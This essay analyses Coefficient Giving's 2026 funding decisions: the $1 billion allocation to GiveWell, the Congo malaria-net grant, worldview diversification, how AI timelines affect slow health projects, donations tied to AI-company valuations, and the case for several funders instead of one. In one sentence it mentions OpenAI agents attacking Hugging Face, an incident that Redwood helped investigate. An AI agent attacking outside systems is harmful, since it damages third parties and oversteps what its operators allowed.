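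Coefficient Giving increased the allocation mainly because it now expected much more future funding for global health, from Good Ventures and others, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). If other donors will soon pay for the cheapest ways to save lives, a dollar does more good now than it will then. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. The organisation called the increase a "one-off surge" and warned that the future money might never arrive.

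Coefficient Giving also halved its standard for health grants. It will now accept grants that save a year of healthy life for $100, up from about $50. By its own conversion, the new standard equals 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's cutoff is 6 times. The last dollar spent through GiveWell would therefore do about a third more good than the last dollar of Coefficient Giving's health work. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its standard or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell doesn't lower its cutoff.

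That conversion is less reliable than it looks. In Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health side, describe having researchers from both organisations assess the same grants. For a 2025 sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, its own researchers' estimates were about three times GiveWell's, whereas the gap in 2022 was 27%. Weighting both teams' views equally, and correcting an assumption about how much of the benefit comes through health, made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before. The teams disagreed this much even though they want to help the same people and mostly use the same methods, so agreeing on an exchange rate between malaria and AI would be much harder.

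The largest grant of any kind so far is for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it would give $212 million and GiveWell $64 million to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which will distribute the nets from 2027 to 2029. Some of the $212 million comes out of the $1 billion, so the two sums can't be added. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that the grant will pay for 92 million nets, half of which nobody would otherwise have distributed, and avert about 67,000 deaths, which is about $4,100 per death.

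Coefficient Giving will also donate to AMF any shares it gets from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It wants its AI policy work to be credibly independent, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial stake in the companies it funds. The shares won't produce cash for some time, and nobody knows what they will be worth. The policy is mainly meant to avoid conflicts of interest, so it is little evidence of how the organisation weighs malaria against AI.

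### Money from other donors

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, about a fifth of the total and more than twice as much as the year before. Some join a fund for one problem, such as lead poisoning or a vaccine against Strep A, and others get tailored grant recommendations. Donors decide how much to give to each cause, and Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants within it.

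Coefficient Giving still describes its policy as worldview diversification, on the grounds that none of the worldviews it finds plausible is clearly much better than the others. It thinks donors who are smaller or have more conviction can reasonably concentrate on one area. As outside money grows, the overall split of funding between areas will depend more on which donors contribute.

Coefficient Giving could cancel out outside donors' effect on the split between causes. Suppose Good Ventures has 80 units, split equally between AI and health, and outside donors give 20 units, all for health. Health then gets 60 and AI 40. If the staff want an equal split overall, they can move 10 of Good Ventures' units from health to AI, which returns the shares to what they were before the outside donations. A donor who cares about the balance between causes has reason to ask whether this will happen.

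Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors AI grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures isn't well positioned to support some areas and organisations.

### Which procedure fits the pattern

Coefficient Giving's budget reflects more than one worldview. It added $825 million for nets and vaccines, which a funder that cared only about preventing an AI catastrophe in the next few years would have had no reason to do. It also gave $160 million to a nonprofit founded the month before, too recently for a funder that trusted only measured results.

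Expected-value weighting is harder to rule out. At $4,100 per death averted, $160 million spent on nets would avert about 39,000 deaths. Even counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the Resolution grant would do as much good if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 200,000. Many people who work on AI risk would expect a larger reduction, though nobody can measure it. A funder that agreed with them would keep moving money from nets to AI until additional AI spending did much less good than the first grants.

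It may already have reached that point, because staff time limits the AI grants more than money does. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff write that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Funding GiveWell's recommendations takes them little time. A funder that judged all its options by a single measure might therefore also send spare money to GiveWell, as long as it didn't expect better uses for it later.

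Dalva's objection depended on the same question. He thought the $1 billion was a mistake because AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years than global health. Another participant replied that Coefficient Giving had much more money to give away, and it wasn't clear that the commitment took much from those causes. Someone else added that Moskovitz had confirmed budgets were rising in every category. Dalva said this made him much less opposed. The reply is a good one for this year's budget, but money spent on bed nets in 2026 still can't be spent on AI in 2028.

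Berger's letter is the best evidence that Coefficient Giving sets separate budgets for different worldviews. He writes that the organisation has tried to equalise the value of the last dollar spent "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that it still faces some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews. The July announcement carefully compares the standard for health grants with GiveWell's, but not with any standard for AI grants. Coefficient Giving therefore seems to split its budget between worldviews and weigh options by expected value within each one, much as in the 2018 plan.

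The shares don't follow Coefficient Giving's credences in each worldview from year to year. GiveWell's planned share rose from a little over 10% in December to perhaps 40% in July because Coefficient Giving had changed its view of future funding, not its ethical views. Managers can spend a bucket of capital faster without changing its long-run share.

The people who made the decision disagree about the procedure. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants have some extra value as a form of worldview diversification, while Reid thinks the comparison of cost-effectiveness already captures that value. They still agreed on $1 billion, so an outsider could not tell from the grant which of them was right about the reasons for it.

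### AI timelines and slow health projects

In late 2026, median forecasts for when AI will be able to do most of what experts do still range from about 2030 (Kokotajlo) to 2050 (the Forecasting Research Institute's experts), with Ord's at 2038, although they don't all define it the same way. Berger, whose timeline differs from Reid's, wrote in March that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI and biosecurity grantmaking, says her timelines have shortened too.

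This disagreement matters for health grants as well as AI grants. Safe transformative AI could make poor countries much richer or produce better medicines, and a catastrophe could kill the people a project was meant to help. In either case, if transformative AI arrives in 2030, a project that would first benefit people in 2038 loses much of its value, while one that benefits them next year loses hardly any.

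Suppose that a slow project, such as developing a vaccine, would save lives only in about 2038 and would do no good if AI arrived first. On Ord's forecast, the project keeps half its expected value, so it must save twice as many lives per dollar as an immediate project to be equally worth funding. On Kokotajlo's, it keeps about a third and must save three times as many. On a forecast with a median of 2050, it must save less than twice as many. If the project would still do half its good after AI arrives, perhaps because the benefits of AI reach poor countries slowly, the multiple falls to about 1.3 on Ord's forecast and 1.5 on Kokotajlo's. How AI would change life in poor countries therefore affects the multiple about as much as when AI arrives.

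Separate budgets can hide this problem. The AI staff might plan for transformative AI to arrive within five years while the health staff fund 15-year projects as though nothing will change, and both could meet their own standards. A funder can reasonably split its money between people who value hens differently, because there may be no common unit for comparing their values. But the date when transformative AI arrives will be the same for malaria grants as for AI safety grants.

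Funders have good reasons to keep the two sides somewhat separate. Many people favour proven health programmes because they distrust speculative forecasts, and applying an AI forecast to those programmes would reintroduce that speculation. A wrong forecast would also damage both halves of the portfolio at once. A funder that had cancelled all its vaccine research in 2016 because some of its advisers expected AI within 10 years would now regret it.

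These reasons support being cautious about the forecast, but not ignoring it. The health side could use a broad distribution over AI scenarios and check whether its large, slow grants still look good across that range. It could set its own credences if it has reasons for them. It would then avoid relying on the AI staff's favourite scenario without assuming that AI will have no effect on health.

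Coefficient Giving's AI forecast already affects how fast it spends its health budget. It wrote in July that safe transformative AI could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health aid, so thinking such AI more likely, or expecting it sooner, is a reason to spend a fixed health budget faster. It called this a secondary reason for the surge and said the implications for its health work were "more nuanced".

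Its effect on the ranking of health projects is less clear. Coefficient Giving's monthly updates list a 2026 call for proposals on health in an era of transformative AI, which offers $10–30 million, at most 3% of the sum for GiveWell. They also list slow projects, such as the Strep A vaccine fund and a $165 million fund to help poorer countries finance their own health systems. These may still be the right choices. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, a working health system could become more valuable, because someone still has to deliver the drugs. Research that AI could soon do better is easier to postpone.

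### Wealth that rises and falls with AI

Much of the money Coefficient Giving expects depends on how investors value AI companies. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges would be worth about $38 billion. Other employees have also made pledges. In his interview with Smith, Berger discussed an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give about $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

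Neither company had gone public at the time of the interview, and people can change their minds about pledges. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the money Coefficient Giving expects for health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to health. If each turned out to be half what the organisation expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount, and if each were 50% higher, the total would be over three times that amount. The organisation thinks the total is as likely to be much higher than it expects as to be low or zero.

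Jack Lewars, who advises major donors and runs a global health fund, writes in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) that AI wealth and short AI timelines now set the budgets for bed nets and vitamin A. He adds that the two largest funders in effective altruism depend on the same volatile source.

For AI safety, this dependence is partly an advantage. If AI progresses quickly, valuations will probably be high and there will be more money for safety when it is most urgent. If progress stalls, the money may disappear, but safety work will also be somewhat less urgent. For health, the dependence is a disadvantage, because donations would be largest if AI is making the world rich and smallest if AI has fallen short of expectations and children are still dying of malaria. The shares promised to AMF have the same drawback.

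The advantage for AI safety isn't guaranteed either. Valuations could crash because AI companies fail to make enough profit, even while their systems become more capable. Safety groups would then lose funding when they needed it most. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) notes that OpenAI brought in Redwood, which depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan argues that if donors with AI shares provide the next wave of funding, the people checking AI companies will depend on those companies' success.

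Early spending could still prove sensible if AI shares crashed. Suppose a funder has 100 units in AI shares, which then lose 70% of their value. If it had spent 60 before the crash, the remaining 40 would be worth 12, so 72 would go to good causes in total. If it had spent only 20, the total would be 44. The harm would come from commitments that assume more money will follow. AMF can still hand out nets it has already paid for, but a research organisation that has tripled its staff needs money for their salaries every year.

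A funder planning only for the boom would encourage every grantee to grow and expect new donors to take over. One that also planned for a crash would favour one-off purchases, pay for several years in advance, and sell some of its AI shares while prices were high. Coefficient Giving acknowledges the risk and has chosen to act now and adjust later. Those adjustments may be harder on its grantees than on the funder itself, particularly grantees like Resolution that have no other funder yet.

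### One large funder or several

Lewars argued in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), before the $1 billion commitment, that new AI wealth should create rivals to Coefficient Giving instead of enlarging it. He writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, and that a single program officer's judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He also warns that if the dominant funder overlooks a kind of project, there may be no one else to fund it, and that a scandal or a fall in the funder's assets would hurt the whole field.

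In the dispute over what Open Philanthropy believed about AI timelines before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's complaint would have been much less serious if several equally large funders had held different views. The lack of such funders still matters now that Coefficient Giving's leadership takes short timelines more seriously. If the leadership goes too far in that direction, work that takes ten years may be hard to fund anywhere.

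Lewars takes seriously the objections that new foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, make worse grants at first, and sometimes fund the same thing twice. As with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, adding independent funders also makes it more likely that one of them will back something harmful. He replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, that they could share information, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He also acknowledges that, as an adviser with a fund of his own, he stands to gain if donors agree with him.

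In a hypothetical case, a funder wrongly rejects 20% of good projects and wrongly accepts 5% of harmful ones. Adding a second, independent funder with the same error rates cuts the chance that both reject a good project to 4%, but raises the chance that at least one accepts a harmful project to almost 10%. This favours having several funders for most health and technical research, where the main danger is that good projects go unfunded, and closer coordination for public campaigns or dangerous biological research, where a bad project could do lasting damage.

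The gain depends on the funders being independent. Two foundations that hire from the same small community, read the same forecasts and hold the same shares would often make the same mistakes, and they would run short of money at the same time.

Coefficient Giving says it wants the health field to depend less on any single funder, including itself, because that would allow more independent judgement and reduce groupthink. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new multi-donor funds in global health, each with its own manager, and offered up to $10 million to develop an idea or $10–50 million or more to start operating. These funds could become alternatives to Coefficient Giving if other donors support them, although Coefficient Giving will initially choose which ones are created.

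Lewars wanted new grantmakers partly because he doubted that any large one could more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving had done so by September. This weakens his argument about capacity but strengthens his argument about concentration, since Coefficient Giving is now a larger part of the field.

The choice also depends on AI timelines. A new foundation might need several years to hire good staff and learn from its mistakes, so starting one is a poor way to prepare for AI that arrives in 2028 but a much better way if it arrives in 2040. A donor unsure of the date could give most of this year's money through experienced grantmakers and also help build new ones, at a cost that would be small compared with the sums they might later direct.
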